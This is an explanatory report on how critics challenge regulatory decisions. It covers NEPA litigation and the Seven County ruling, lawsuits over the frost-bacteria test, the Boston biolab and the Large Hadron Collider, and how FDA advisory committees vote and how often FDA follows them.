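The Court's comments on remedies may be the most damaging part of its decision for critics. Even if a statement has a serious gap, a court need not cancel the approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project had it studied the matter properly. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, took nearly the opposite view in 1984, writing that judges could refuse an injunction for a NEPA violation only in rare circumstances. A critic who finds an omission now also has to show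 that it could have changed the result, which is hard when the agency has already said it wants the project.

Under the opinion, a company can still sue an agency that rejects its project for giving environmental harm too much weight, but NEPA does not let critics argue that an agency gave that harm too little weight.

Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues would have decided the case more narrowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* explains that, in their view, the Board had no legal authority to reject the railway over the effects of drilling or refining, so studying those effects would have served no purpose. By that reasoning, an agency would still have to study any effect it could act on. The majority gives agencies more room to leave such effects out.

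Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) left open whether the decision had clarified the existing standard, modified it or created a new one. Lower courts have treated it as a clear instruction to defer. *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a review of dozens of later rulings by the law firm WilmerHale, found that judges deferred to agencies at nearly every stage of the process. Agencies could still lose if they broke a specific regulatory requirement or failed to explain their approach reasonably. This brings NEPA cases closer to ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review. A NEPA challenger probably now needs to show an omission about as glaring as the agency's failure to consider airbags in *State Farm*.

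### Page limits, deadlines and the end of the common regulations

Most of the 423 impact statements that state highway departments drafted between June and August 1971 had fewer than 15 pages. Final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, plus 1,042 pages of appendices. Agencies had learned to study everything a challenger might raise, a practice known as "litigation proofing". According to Bennon and Wilson, opponents looked for topics an agency had missed, because judges deferred much less to agencies on missing topics than on their conclusions.

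In June 2023 Congress amended NEPA to limit a statement to 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project, not counting appendices. The agency must also finish within two years, though it can extend the deadline. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a group that generally supports business, complains that caveats in the law give the deadline little effect. A project's sponsor can sue over a missed deadline, but critics have no matching right to demand more time. Since July 2025 a sponsor has also been able to get a statement within a year by paying a fee of 125 percent of its cost.

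Agencies were already getting faster before these limits could have had much effect. The Council on Environmental Quality measured the time from notice of intent to final statement for 1,903 environmental impact statements finalized from 2010 to 2024.

| Final statements issued in | 2013–2016 | 2017–2020 | 2021–2024 | 2024 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 3.5 years | 3.1 years | 2.4 years | 2.2 years |
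| Finished within two years | 21% | 27% | 39% | 41% |

These figures do not show how much of the time was due to critics. The Council included periods when a sponsor had run out of money or an agency had put the work aside. It also left out statements that agencies withdrew, so a project that opponents defeated partway through does not appear.

The regulations that set out the common procedure no longer exist. The Council issued them in 1978 under an executive order from President Carter, and President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025. The Council concluded that it might no longer have authority to bind other agencies, and in February it published an interim final rule removing the regulations. The rule took effect on April 11, fifteen days after comments closed.

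The Council on Environmental Quality received about 108,385 submissions on the removal of its National Environmental Policy Act regulations. About 90,123 were form letters, and only about 457 were unique comments. None changed the Council's view of its authority, and it adopted the removal without changes in January 2026, in the final version of *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). The Council maintained that it had not needed to take comments.

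NEPA still applies, but each agency now follows mainly its own procedures, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. As a result, critics may lose a chance to object early. The duty to publish a draft for comment came from the Council's regulations; the 1970 Act only required officials to consult other agencies. Since 2023 the Act has required agencies to invite comment in the notice of intent, but at that stage they have not yet written anything for critics to test. Whether critics see a draft depends largely on the agency. Under the Council's non-binding replacement guidance, agencies need to consider only the "proposed action at hand", according to Harvard Law School's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*.

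### How often challengers win

Agencies win most NEPA cases. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that wants faster approval of energy and forestry projects, has published two of the larger counts. *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024) covered appeals, and *The Procedural Hangover* (2025) added cases from the district courts, where most suits begin. The National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP) counts appellate rulings every year.

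| Source | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough Institute, 2024 study | 387 appeals, 2013–2022 | Agencies won about 80% |
| Breakthrough Institute, 2025 study | Over 1,400 district and appellate cases | 26% of rulings found a flaw and ordered a remedy |
| NAEP | Appellate rulings, 2022 | Agencies won 78%, or 85% counting partial wins |
| NAEP | Appellate rulings, 2025 | Agencies won 71%, or 81% counting partial wins |

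The 2025 figure is lower than the 2022 one, even though the Supreme Court decided *Seven County* in late May 2025. The 2025 figure covers only about 32 cases, so a few different outcomes would change the percentage noticeably, and judges decided some of those cases before the Supreme Court ruled.

Legal Planet, a blog by environmental law scholars, called the reliance on appeals a "fatal weakness" of the 2024 study. Many suits end in the district court, so a sample of appeals leaves them out. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025) found the follow-up better and more open about its limits, but objected that its conclusions did not reflect those limits.

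Neither win rate includes settlements. Adelman and Glicksman, two legal scholars whose work Bennon and Wilson review, found that about 35 percent of the roughly 100 NEPA cases filed in district courts each year settled. A critic who settles may have obtained a new route, a smaller project or only legal fees.

The share of decisions that end up in court depends heavily on which decisions a researcher counts. Ruple and Race, in another study that Bennon and Wilson discuss, estimated that opponents challenged about 0.22 percent of NEPA decisions, or one in 450, but almost all NEPA decisions were categorical exclusions for minor actions. Bennon and Wilson looked at 355 large transport and energy projects that completed a full statement between 2010 and 2018. They found that 100 of them, or 28 percent, faced lawsuits, and 89 of those faced a claim under NEPA. The 28 percent figure is more relevant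 to a critic of a large and risky project.

Solar had the highest litigation rate of any sector with more than one project, at 64 percent of 22 projects. About half of pipelines and 38 percent of wind projects also drew suits, compared with 26 percent of new highways. NEPA lets anyone with standing and a lawyer raise a local harm. Courts ask only whether the agency studied that harm, and do not weigh it against the project's wider environmental benefits.

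### Delay and settlement as leverage

Critics rarely win, so many people argue that their real influence comes from delaying projects. The Supreme Court's majority took this view in *Seven County*, describing NEPA as a "blunt and haphazard tool" for opponents trying to stop or slow construction.

In the Breakthrough Institute's 2024 study, an average of 4.2 years passed between the publication of an agency's review and the end of the appeal. That isn't the same as a 4.2-year delay, because the period starts before anyone has sued and a lawsuit does not stop work unless a judge orders it, although a bank may refuse to lend while a case is pending. In the 2025 study, which covered a wider set of cases, the median time in court was one year and seven months, and 7 percent of projects were in litigation for more than six years.

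The Institute's main example is the Smokey Project, a plan to thin about 7,000 acres of forest in northern California to reduce wildfire risk. The Forest Service finished its review in 2012, and an environmental group sued the following year. In February 2017 a judge found that the agency had not looked hard enough at the effects on the northern spotted owl or considered a reasonable range of alternatives. The judge stopped the project until the agency supplied more analysis, then lifted the order in March 2018. The group lost its appeal in June 2019. In 2020 the largest fire in California's history burned the whole area before the work had properly begun.

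The critics were right about the law and obtained the missing analysis, but the agency did not change its mind. Their suit also took years, and thinning during that time might have reduced the damage from the fire, though the Institute accepts that nobody can tell by how much. But the injunction lasted only 13 months and ended more than two years before the fire, so it cannot explain the whole delay.

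Bennon and Wilson draw on histories of two older cases that show more directly how a threat of delay can lead to concessions. The planners of Boston's "Big Dig", which put a highway under the city, signed more than 1,500 agreements to offset the project's effects, partly to avoid lawsuits. These agreements accounted for half of the project's total cost. In Los Angeles, opponents of the Century Freeway won an injunction in 1972, after the state had cleared a third of the route. The state settled in 1979 and agreed, among other things, to build housing expected to cost $300 million, for a project originally budgeted at $500 million. The freeway opened in 1993.

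Concessions like these depend on how much waiting costs the sponsor, and only loosely on how good the objection is. Bennon and Wilson's comparison of sectors supports this. New highways, which mostly use public money, spent an average of 9.6 years in review, compared with 2.4 years for solar projects, which mostly use private money and faced far more lawsuits afterward. They suggest that public agencies keep revising a study to avoid a suit, while private investors would rather risk one than leave their money idle. Highways and solar farms differ in many other ways, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

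They also found that projects with lawsuits were more likely to be cancelled, even after controlling for sector. By autumn 2022, sponsors had cancelled 14 percent of the projects in the sample. The link does not prove that lawsuits cause cancellations, because a badly planned or unpopular project is likely to be both sued and cancelled. Projects in states with strict environmental laws of their own were less likely to be cancelled, possibly because sponsors there plan for those laws by only putting forward projects with strong political support.

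Those who think the delay from environmental review is exaggerated point to other causes. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, cites earlier findings that much of the timeline for renewable energy projects falls outside NEPA review. The Center for Progressive Reform, which supports strong regulation, concludes that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay.

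### Evidence that statements improve projects

NEPA's supporters argue that an agency that has to study harms and alternatives, and publish what it finds, will sometimes notice a better option or be too embarrassed to choose a bad one. Agencies also had to hire environmental scientists to write the statements, and those scientists then took part in planning. Bennon and Wilson, who are critical of NEPA litigation, accept that the law has probably benefited the environment, but say nobody could prove it because there is no United States without NEPA to compare with.

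The statistical evidence is indirect. Adelman and Glicksman found that environmental groups won more often than other plaintiffs between 2001 and 2015, and argued that groups suing only to cause delay would have won less often. This is reasonable evidence that many of the suits had merit, but it doesn't show that they improved the projects. A group with a sound legal claim may also want the delay more than the analysis. Ruple and Race found that agencies that spent longer on their statements tended to face fewer lawsuits. This could mean that careful study resolves disputes, but it could equally mean that a long enough statement leaves opponents no grounds to sue.

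Brooks and Liscow's study of freeways comes closer to measuring changes in the projects themselves. Spending per mile more than tripled in real terms between 1956 and 1993, although the prices of labour and materials barely changed. After 1970, freeways also had more bridges and tunnels and took less direct routes. Brooks and Liscow attribute much of this to "citizen voice", meaning residents' increased power to alter plans. The extra bends and tunnels suggest that nearby residents did obtain changes, though wealthier areas seem to have benefited most. The study cannot separate the effects of NEPA from those of other laws of the period.

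A 2010 survey of Forest Service officials is less encouraging. When deciding whether a project needed a full statement, officials often ranked the likelihood of a lawsuit and the degree of public controversy above the likely environmental effects. Critics clearly influenced the amount of paperwork, but the survey does not show whether this benefited the forest.

The evidence for influence through delay and bargaining is therefore stronger than the evidence for influence through better information, though the two often work together. Boston's planners had reason to sign their agreements because opponents could sue, and some of the agreements reduced harms to people living beside the construction. *Seven County* weakens the threat behind such bargains, because a sponsor has less reason to make concessions if a judge is unlikely to stop the work. The effect would probably appear in settlements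 before it appears in win rates. Bennon and Wilson had trouble finding settlement records even for large projects, and they recommend that agencies publish all their litigation documents and list what each project's concessions cost.

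## Three lawsuits over risky science: engineered bacteria, a pathogen laboratory and a particle collider

Most NEPA suits concern familiar harms, such as damage to a forest or noise from a road. In the three cases below, outsiders used environmental review to dispute experts' assurances about a new danger. Opponents of a field test in California and a laboratory in Boston won because they found gaps in the safety studies that a layperson could understand. Opponents of a particle collider near Geneva alleged that it could destroy the Earth, and lost before any judge considered the physics.

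### The bacteria test and its one sentence on spread

Some bacteria that live on leaves help ice form, which makes frost more damaging to crops. Pendorf (1985), in *Regulating the Environmental Release of Genetically Engineered Organisms*, put the annual damage to frost-sensitive crops at $1 billion to $3 billion. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, had altered the bacteria so that they no longer helped ice form. They planned to apply the altered bacteria to potatoes, tomatoes and beans, hoping to crowd out the natural ones.

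The scientists needed permission from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, because their university accepted NIH money for genetic engineering. NIH had banned outdoor releases in 1976, but from 1978 its director could make exceptions for experiments that posed no significant risk. In October 1982 NIH's advisory committee on genetic engineering backed a test at six sites by 7 to 5, with two abstentions. Members had asked about the number of sites, the lack of information and possible effects on rainfall. The director postponed a decision, the scientists cut the plan to one site, and in April 1983 the committee approved it 19 to 0. The director then gave permission, saying that the test posed no significant risk.

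The Foundation on Economic Trends, a campaign group led by Jeremy Rifkin, sued in September 1983 with two other groups, arguing that NIH had not properly studied the environmental effects. They could make this case from the documents available to them, which included the scientists' proposals and the committee's minutes. NIH had warned in the impact statement for its 1976 rules that altered organisms might escape, find a place to live and multiply. Yet the minutes had only one sentence on the spread of the Berkeley bacteria, according to which insects or wind might carry some of them away but few would survive the trip. The committee's evaluator had taken that sentence almost word for word from the scientists' own proposal.

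A federal judge stopped the test in May 1984, about a week before it was due to begin, and barred NIH from approving any other release. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit lifted the wider ban but kept the one on the Berkeley test. NIH had accepted that some bacteria might spread but had not considered how that would affect the environment. The university argued that similar bacteria already lived in nature and that chemically altered ones had caused no harm. The judges rejected this argument by quoting the scientists' proposal, which had promoted the engineered bacteria as more stable and competitive than the chemically altered ones.

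The court required NIH to write an adequate assessment before the test could go ahead, but it did not find the bacteria dangerous. It said NIH could not simply call the effects unknown. Under the regulations of the time, high uncertainty was a reason to do a full impact statement.

The D.C. Circuit could have refused to hear the critics, because nobody had sent comments when NIH announced the proposal in the Federal Register and invited them. The court made an exception to the usual bar on new objections because this was the first release of its kind and NIH already knew that the bacteria might spread. Judge MacKinnon agreed with the result but criticised the foundation for staying silent. If it had objected in time, he wrote, NIH would probably have responded, and the judges would have had a better record. He also pointed out that the committee's close first vote had led to the smaller experiment.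 The cut from six sites to one was the largest change made to the test itself, and it came before the lawsuit.

After the ruling, the university's lawyer hoped to run the test that spring, according to Kimball's *Deliberate Release of Genetically Altered Frost Inhibiting Bacteria* (1985), but it took two more years. Meanwhile, a company called Advanced Genetic Sciences obtained a permit for a similar test from the EPA, which regulates pesticides. The foundation sued again, but a federal court upheld the permit in March 1986, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). Opponents had more success with Monterey County's board of supervisors, which imposed a moratorium that forced the company to look for another site, as *Deliberate Release* (1988) recounts. The first approved field test began in 1987, when the company sprayed a plot of strawberries.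 The Berkeley scientists planted their treated potatoes the same spring.

The foundation struggled to repeat its success in *Heckler*. Fogelman explains that in December 1986 a court dismissed its challenge to the government's new framework for regulating biotechnology because the foundation lacked standing. The Environmental Law Reporter summarizes two later losses. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Lyng* (1988), the court found that the foundation lacked standing for some of its claims about a genetically altered animal vaccine, and upheld the government's decision not to write an impact statement. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Bowen* (1989), the court allowed NIH to revise its rules without a new impact statement because its earlier studies already covered the risks. The agencies had probably learned to put more analysis in writing, so critics had fewer obvious gaps to find.

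### The Boston laboratory and the wrong worst case

In 2003 Boston University won a $120 million federal grant to build a laboratory for research on dangerous pathogens, according to Katsnelson (2008), *NIH to re-review Boston biolab*. The laboratory would operate at biosafety level 4, the highest containment level, used for diseases such as Ebola. The site was in Boston's densely populated South End.

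Under Massachusetts's own environmental review law, a developer writes a report on a project's effects, the public comments on it, and the state's secretary of environmental affairs certifies whether it is adequate. The developer here was a partnership of the university and its affiliated hospital. Its draft report covered parking, shadows and solar glare but did not discuss the research planned for the laboratory.

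A community group, Alternatives for Community & Environment, objected in a long comment letter and repeatedly asked the developer to consider sites in less crowded areas. The secretary told the developer to respond to the letter and to analyse a "worst case" failure of the laboratory's containment.

The developer's consultants imagined that somebody dropped a container of dried anthrax, releasing ten billion spores, and that every containment system failed. They calculated that the most exposed person outside would inhale 0.0024 of a spore, and concluded that the risk to the public was practically zero. But anthrax does not spread from person to person, so the scenario left out the possibility of an epidemic. The final report also examined no sites outside the South End. The secretary certified it anyway in November 2004.

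Residents sued, and a state judge cancelled the certificate. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld that decision in *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority* (2007). The developer and its allies had argued that the law covered only damage that was "likely", and that a release of pathogens was very unlikely. The court held that the law instead covered damage that would be likely if a release happened, as it would be in a crowded city. This interpretation helps people who object to an improbable disaster, because they don't have to prove that the accident itself is probable.

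Justice Cordy agreed that the secretary had acted arbitrarily, but wrote separately to limit the ruling. In his view, Massachusetts law does not require the secretary to ask for worst-case studies, and the secretary erred by asking for two specific studies and then approving a report that did not adequately provide either. If he is right, the residents owed much of their victory to the comment letter, which had persuaded the secretary to demand a study of other sites. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Supreme Judicial Court Finds MEPA Certification Arbitrary* (2008) called the decision unusual, because the secretary normally has wide discretion.

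The critics had also not known that three researchers in a lower-security laboratory at the university's medical centre had caught tularemia, a bacterial disease. A state laboratory confirmed the infection three days before the secretary certified the report, but the developer did not tell the secretary until February 2005. The secretary declined to reopen the review. The medical centre considered the public to be at no risk because tularemia does not spread between people, but the infections were still relevant to how far the developer's assurances about accidents should be trusted.

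### The Council's criticism and the second assessment

Opponents were also fighting the laboratory in federal court. After a ruling there raised safety concerns, NIH wrote a further risk assessment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *National Research Council Report slams NIH findings on Boston U containment lab*. Boston University's *Scientists Fault Report on NEIDL* reports that NIH concluded the South End was at least as safe as the less populated sites it had considered.

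The state asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to check this work. In November 2007 the Council found NIH's draft "not sound and credible", according to the National Academies' *NIH Draft Report Does Not Adequately Analyze Risks of Biocontainment Laboratory* (2007). The Council's *Technical Input on the National Institutes of Health's Draft Supplementary Risk Assessments* (2007) objects that the pathogens NIH had chosen did not represent a worst case and that its analysis should have included diseases that spread easily. NIH also needed to show that its model responded properly to population density. Otherwise, the model could not reliably compare a city with the countryside, which was its purpose.

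NIH had chosen the pathogens with the community, and the Council thought this process had apparently led to the wrong selection. Residents had good reason to demand a study of contagious diseases, but that did not make them experts in choosing which ones to model. The Council could identify specific technical faults behind their general complaint, and NIH could not easily dismiss the Council's reviewers as frightened neighbours.

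In March 2008 NIH set up a panel of outside experts to guide a new assessment, while the NIH director maintained that the risks were "extremely low". The Council kept reviewing the work, and in 2010 it criticised the consultants for using expert opinion where they lacked data on 13 pathogens, according to Boston University's *NRC Finds Flaws in Draft of NEIDL Risks*. NIH finished the assessment in 2012 and again found the risk to the public low. A federal judge in Boston upheld the assessment in *Allen v. National Institutes of Health* (2013), and the city's health commission approved level 4 research in December 2017.

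The laboratory stayed where the university had wanted it. Construction was already under way when NIH began the second assessment, which made moving it increasingly unrealistic. The critics obtained a much better study, and the most dangerous research started years later than planned. The record of the dispute does not show how much safer the laboratory became as a result.

### The collider suit that never reached the physics

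The Large Hadron Collider is a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border in which physicists smash particles together at very high energies. CERN, a European intergovernmental organisation, built and runs it. In March 2008, a few months before it was due to start, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued CERN and several US government bodies in Hawaii. They alleged that the collisions could produce one of three things that might destroy the Earth:

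- a "strangelet", a piece of exotic matter that would convert the whole planet into more of itself
- a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet
- a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle that would set off a runaway reaction.

CERN's safety group had published a review of these dangers and found "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter. The plaintiffs could read the review, and they acknowledged in their complaint that scientists had competing theories about what the collisions would do.

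The plaintiffs in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008) argued that the US government had to write an environmental impact statement because it had helped pay for the collider. Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case because the US role was too small to count as a "major Federal action" under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The government had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the $5.84 billion construction cost, and other courts had found shares of 10 percent, 6 percent and 1.6 percent too low. The United States could also attend meetings of CERN's council but could not vote. The plaintiffs disputed this at the hearing but gave the judge no substantial written evidence. Gillmor added that Congress did not pass NEPA to let scientists' disagreements about the collider "proceed in federal court".

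A federal appeals court affirmed the dismissal in August 2010, this time for lack of standing. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reprints the short opinion, which gives three grounds. First, Wagner had not shown a "credible threat of harm", because a speculative fear does not count as an injury. Second, the lack of an impact statement would not have caused the destruction of the Earth that he feared. Third, a US court could not help him, because the government did not control the collider and he had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010) reports that the collider had by then reached half of its full energy.

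Neither court ruled on the physics, but the appeals judges came close to making a scientific judgement when they called the threat speculative. They did not discuss CERN's safety review or the plaintiffs' theories. This is difficult for critics, because a judge may want proof that a danger is credible before looking at the evidence for it. The other two grounds are stronger, since they would apply even if the danger were real.

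### Why the smaller flaws succeeded

| Part of the procedure | Engineered bacteria | Boston laboratory | Particle collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| When critics objected | After NIH had approved the test | From the draft report onwards | After the US had supplied its parts |
| Evidence they could see | Proposals, notices and committee minutes | The developer's reports, but not the infections in time | CERN's published safety review |
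| Who could object | Anyone could comment, and nobody disputed standing on appeal | Anyone could comment, and residents could sue | The plaintiffs lacked standing |
| Who had to answer | NIH | The developer and the state secretary, then NIH | Nobody the court had power over |
| What critics could force | A proper assessment before the test | Studies of contagious disease and other sites | Nothing |

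A judge could check the successful objections without settling any scientific dispute, by seeing that the minutes had only one sentence on a subject or that anthrax is not contagious. The officials had also raised both issues themselves, when NIH warned about escaping organisms in 1976 and when the Massachusetts secretary asked for a worst-case study. Critics only had to show that the officials had not followed through.

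Wagner and Sancho could not point to a similar omission, because CERN had already addressed their fears. To win on the science, they would have needed a judge to accept their physics over that of CERN's safety group. Sheldon Glashow and Frank Wilczek, both Nobel laureates in physics, had also filed a brief against them.

Courts do not always ignore speculative harms. As with the collider, nobody had shown that the frost bacteria would damage anything, and a congressional subcommittee had described such releases as a "low probability, high consequence risk". The D.C. Circuit took the uncertainty as a reason for more study, whereas the appeals court in the collider case took it as a reason not to hear the plaintiffs.

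The collider case is also a poor test of how courts treat catastrophic risks, because the plaintiffs would have lost even if they had found a simple arithmetical error in CERN's safety review. The US share of the cost would still have been under 10 percent, and CERN would still have been outside the court's reach.

The need for a federal connection also limited the bacteria case. The court could stop the university's experiment because it needed NIH's approval. The trial judge refused to block NIH from approving experiments that some companies had submitted voluntarily, because he doubted he had the power to do so.

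Agencies can fix small, checkable flaws, which limits what critics gain by suing over them. The foundation wanted to stop releases of engineered organisms, and many of the Boston residents wanted the laboratory built somewhere else. They won better documentation and several years of delay, but officials then approved both projects. A critic worried mainly about a catastrophe can use an omission to get into court, but the agency still decides whether the risk is acceptable.

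The bacteria case would be harder to win today. The court relied partly on federal regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew in 2025, and the Supreme Court now expects judges to defer to agencies on how much detail an environmental study needs. NIH could argue that one sentence on the spread of bacteria was enough, although its failure to consider the consequences would still be a serious weakness. The Boston residents won under Massachusetts law, which those federal changes do not affect. Critics may therefore have a better chance under a state environmental law than under NEPA when a project needs a state permit or state money.

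## Drug advisory committees: how outside experts vote and how often the regulator follows

The frost-bacteria experiment shrank from six sites to one after an advisory committee split over it, before anyone sued. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, puts questions to similar committees at public meetings. The members, mostly outside experts, examine the evidence and usually vote before the FDA decides, so the agency can still act on their objections. However, the FDA picks the experts, writes the questions and makes the final decision.

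### Who sits on a committee

The FDA has about 30 committees, on subjects such as cancer drugs, vaccines and medical devices. According to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the agency generally asks for nominations in the Federal Register and appoints most members for up to four years. The health secretary and the FDA commissioner can also appoint people directly. The two committees that review opioids each have 11 regular voting members, one of whom represents consumers. A drug industry representative may sit with them but cannot vote. In April 2025 the commissioner said the FDA would remove industry representatives wherever the law allowed.

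FDA also adds temporary members for particular meetings, usually because they know the disease or the type of drug. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, counted the voters at 88 drug meetings and found that half were temporary. FDA therefore chooses much of the panel after it knows which drug the panel will judge. FDA's later action matched the majority view of temporary members at 88 percent of the meetings and that of permanent members at 81 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. When the temporary members' majority disagreed with FDA, it was more permissive than the agency in 9 of 11 cases, compared with 10 of 17 for permanent members.

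Federal law generally bars members from meetings that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or child. Members list their related investments, grants and consulting work on a form. If FDA staff find a conflict, they exclude the member or seek a waiver on the grounds that the panel needs the member's expertise or that the interest is too small to matter. Staff also look for relationships that could make a member seem biased. FDA must publish the details of a financial waiver at least 15 days before the meeting, but it does not disclose decisions to admit members despite the appearance of bias.

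GAO reviewed 17 meetings of the opioid committees held between June 2018 and May 2025. FDA sent 496 invitations to these meetings and made 15 exclusions, granted one financial waiver and issued seven authorisations for members who might have seemed biased. The waiver went to someone who owned $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms and was due to assess an injection for leg pain. Conflicts at these meetings seem to have been uncommon, but outsiders cannot check how FDA decides what counts as one. The agency withdrew its guidance on the subject in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress required new guidance.

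### What the panel reads and hears

The company writes a briefing document that argues for its drug, and FDA's scientists write their own assessment and can be blunt in public. In June 2026 they pointed out shortcomings in the data for Moderna's flu vaccine, as Alvarado (2026) reported in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine* two days before the panel met.

The documents sometimes also set the company's case for approval beside FDA's reasons for or against it, a format known as "point-counterpoint". Richard Pazdur, then head of FDA's cancer centre, said committee members really liked the format (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes*). Caleb Alexander of Johns Hopkins University advised against it because he found it too subjective.

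A committee meeting can make public some trial results that would otherwise stay confidential, as Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. The FDA presents legally protected data to the panel in a closed session, but it must present any summary it is allowed to release in the open session (FindLaw, *Portions of advisory committee meetings*). The main drawback for outside critics is that they may have little time to respond. Anyone who first learned of the staff's doubts about Moderna's vaccine from the press had two days to prepare a response.

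Every meeting includes an open public hearing. According to FDA (2013) guidance, the hearing lasts at least an hour unless the speakers finish sooner. People who want to be sure of a place must ask in advance, and they usually get five to ten minutes. If too many apply, FDA may hold a lottery or tell people with similar views to share a slot. Panel members may question the speakers, but the speakers have no right to question the company or the agency's staff. Under the regulation on FindLaw, the chair decides whether to allow any other public participation.

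The company under review cannot speak during this hour, but it can help others speak. The 17 opioid meetings included 137 public presentations. In 109 of them, the speaker addressed financial interests, and most said they had none. Others said the drug company had paid for their travel or asked them to come. FDA encourages speakers to disclose such links but does not require it, and its guidance is that panel members should not press them. The panel may therefore never learn that the manufacturer paid for the travel of a patient who praised its drug.

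### The question, the vote and the decision

FDA's approach to voting dates from its guidance to staff and committee members (FDA, 2008). A question should have few qualifiers and should not lead the voter. Members discuss it first and then vote simultaneously, so that early votes do not sway later ones. Someone then reads out each name and vote for the record, and members can explain their choices. The chair may propose an extra question but should check with FDA officials first. According to eCFR's *Meetings of an advisory committee*, the agency also approves the agenda, but members who disagree with the majority may file a separate report.

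FDA controls the questions its committees vote on, which can limit what a vote means. For the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, FDA asked whether approval should wait for the results of clinical trials. Most members voted to wait in both cases, but FDA approved both drugs before the results arrived. A vote to wait is easier to set aside than a finding that a drug does not work, because the agency can say that delay would harm patients.

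Committee votes do not bind FDA. Its regulations, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*, give the commissioner "sole discretion" over any matter a committee considers. A practical argument for this rule is that a committee normally has to give its view on the day it meets, with the data it has, while FDA can ask the company for another analysis or a new study and decide months later.

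Before FDA approves a drug whose active ingredient it has never approved, the U.S. Code (2020) requires it to either refer the drug to an advisory committee or summarise in its decision letter why it did not. This provision does not require FDA to consult a committee before rejecting a drug. It also does not require FDA to follow a committee's advice or to explain why it went against it.

Outsiders have few other ways to press an objection. They can file a citizen petition, which FDA must answer, though perhaps only provisionally. They can ask for a committee to consider a particular drug, but the commissioner may refuse. Few critics have standing to sue. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors who opposed looser rules for the abortion drug mifepristone could not sue. By contrast, a company can request a formal hearing if FDA proposes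 to refuse its application. Critics have occasionally had similar rights, as in the dispute over the sweetener aspartame, which went to a scientific tribunal instead of an advisory committee.

### How often FDA follows the vote

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which FDA advisory committees voted on drugs, devices and other products. The FDA's final action differed from the committee's advice in 22 percent of cases. In three quarters of these, the FDA was stricter than the committee, usually by declining to approve a product or new use that the committee had supported.

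Daval and colleagues looked only at prescription drugs, from 2010 to 2021. FDA followed 262 of 298 votes, or 88 percent. When the committee voted on a drug's first approval, FDA eventually approved 97 percent of the drugs with a positive vote, but also a third of those with a negative one. These results make FDA look more lenient than its advisers, which seems to contradict the earlier study.

Most of the contradiction probably comes from how long the researchers waited. Zhang and colleagues checked what FDA had done within a year of the vote. If the agency took 14 months to approve a drug that the panel had backed, their method would count this as FDA being stricter than the panel. Daval and colleagues measured first approvals both ways:

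| Committee's vote on a first approval | FDA had followed it after one year | FDA had followed it by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The later totals are lower because they leave out eight votes that a second committee vote had replaced. After one year, the FDA was about equally likely to follow positive and negative votes. It later approved more drugs from both groups, which raised its agreement with positive votes and lowered its agreement with negative ones. Approval typically took 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

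FDA approved 20 drugs after a negative vote, but at least 12 of those approvals came more than a year later, when the company may have had new evidence, so the 20 can't all be counted as FDA overruling its advisers. FDA rarely asked the panel to look at any new evidence. It held a second vote on only eight drugs in the whole period. Panels changed from no to yes on six of them and voted yes both times on the other two, and FDA approved all eight.

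Critics have less success with safety votes. FDA disagreed with the panel in 48 percent of the safety votes that Zhang and colleagues studied, and was stricter in only one of the 13 disagreements, according to BioWorld (2019). In most of these disagreements, the panel wanted a new warning or restriction and FDA did not impose it. Zhang suggested that the agency may avoid new action of any kind to protect its credibility. Daval and colleagues found much higher agreement on safety, in 23 of 26 votes, but both samples are small and the studies covered different products and years. It may be harder to get FDA to restrict a drug already on sale than to keep a new one off the market, but the evidence is limited.

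### Why agreement is not influence

In Daval and colleagues' final count of 207 first-approval votes, the panels favoured 71 percent of the drugs and FDA approved 78 percent. At those rates, the two would have agreed 62 percent of the time by chance. They actually agreed 88 percent of the time, so their decisions were connected, though not necessarily by the panels' advice.

Daval and colleagues offer three explanations. The panel may persuade FDA, it may correctly predict what FDA was going to do anyway, or FDA may organise the meeting to favour the result it wants. The second is hard to dismiss because the staff give the panel their assessment before it meets, so when the panel rejects a drug the staff had criticised, the objection may have started with the staff. The third is also possible, since FDA appoints the members and writes the questions, but the voting records do not show how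 often this happens.

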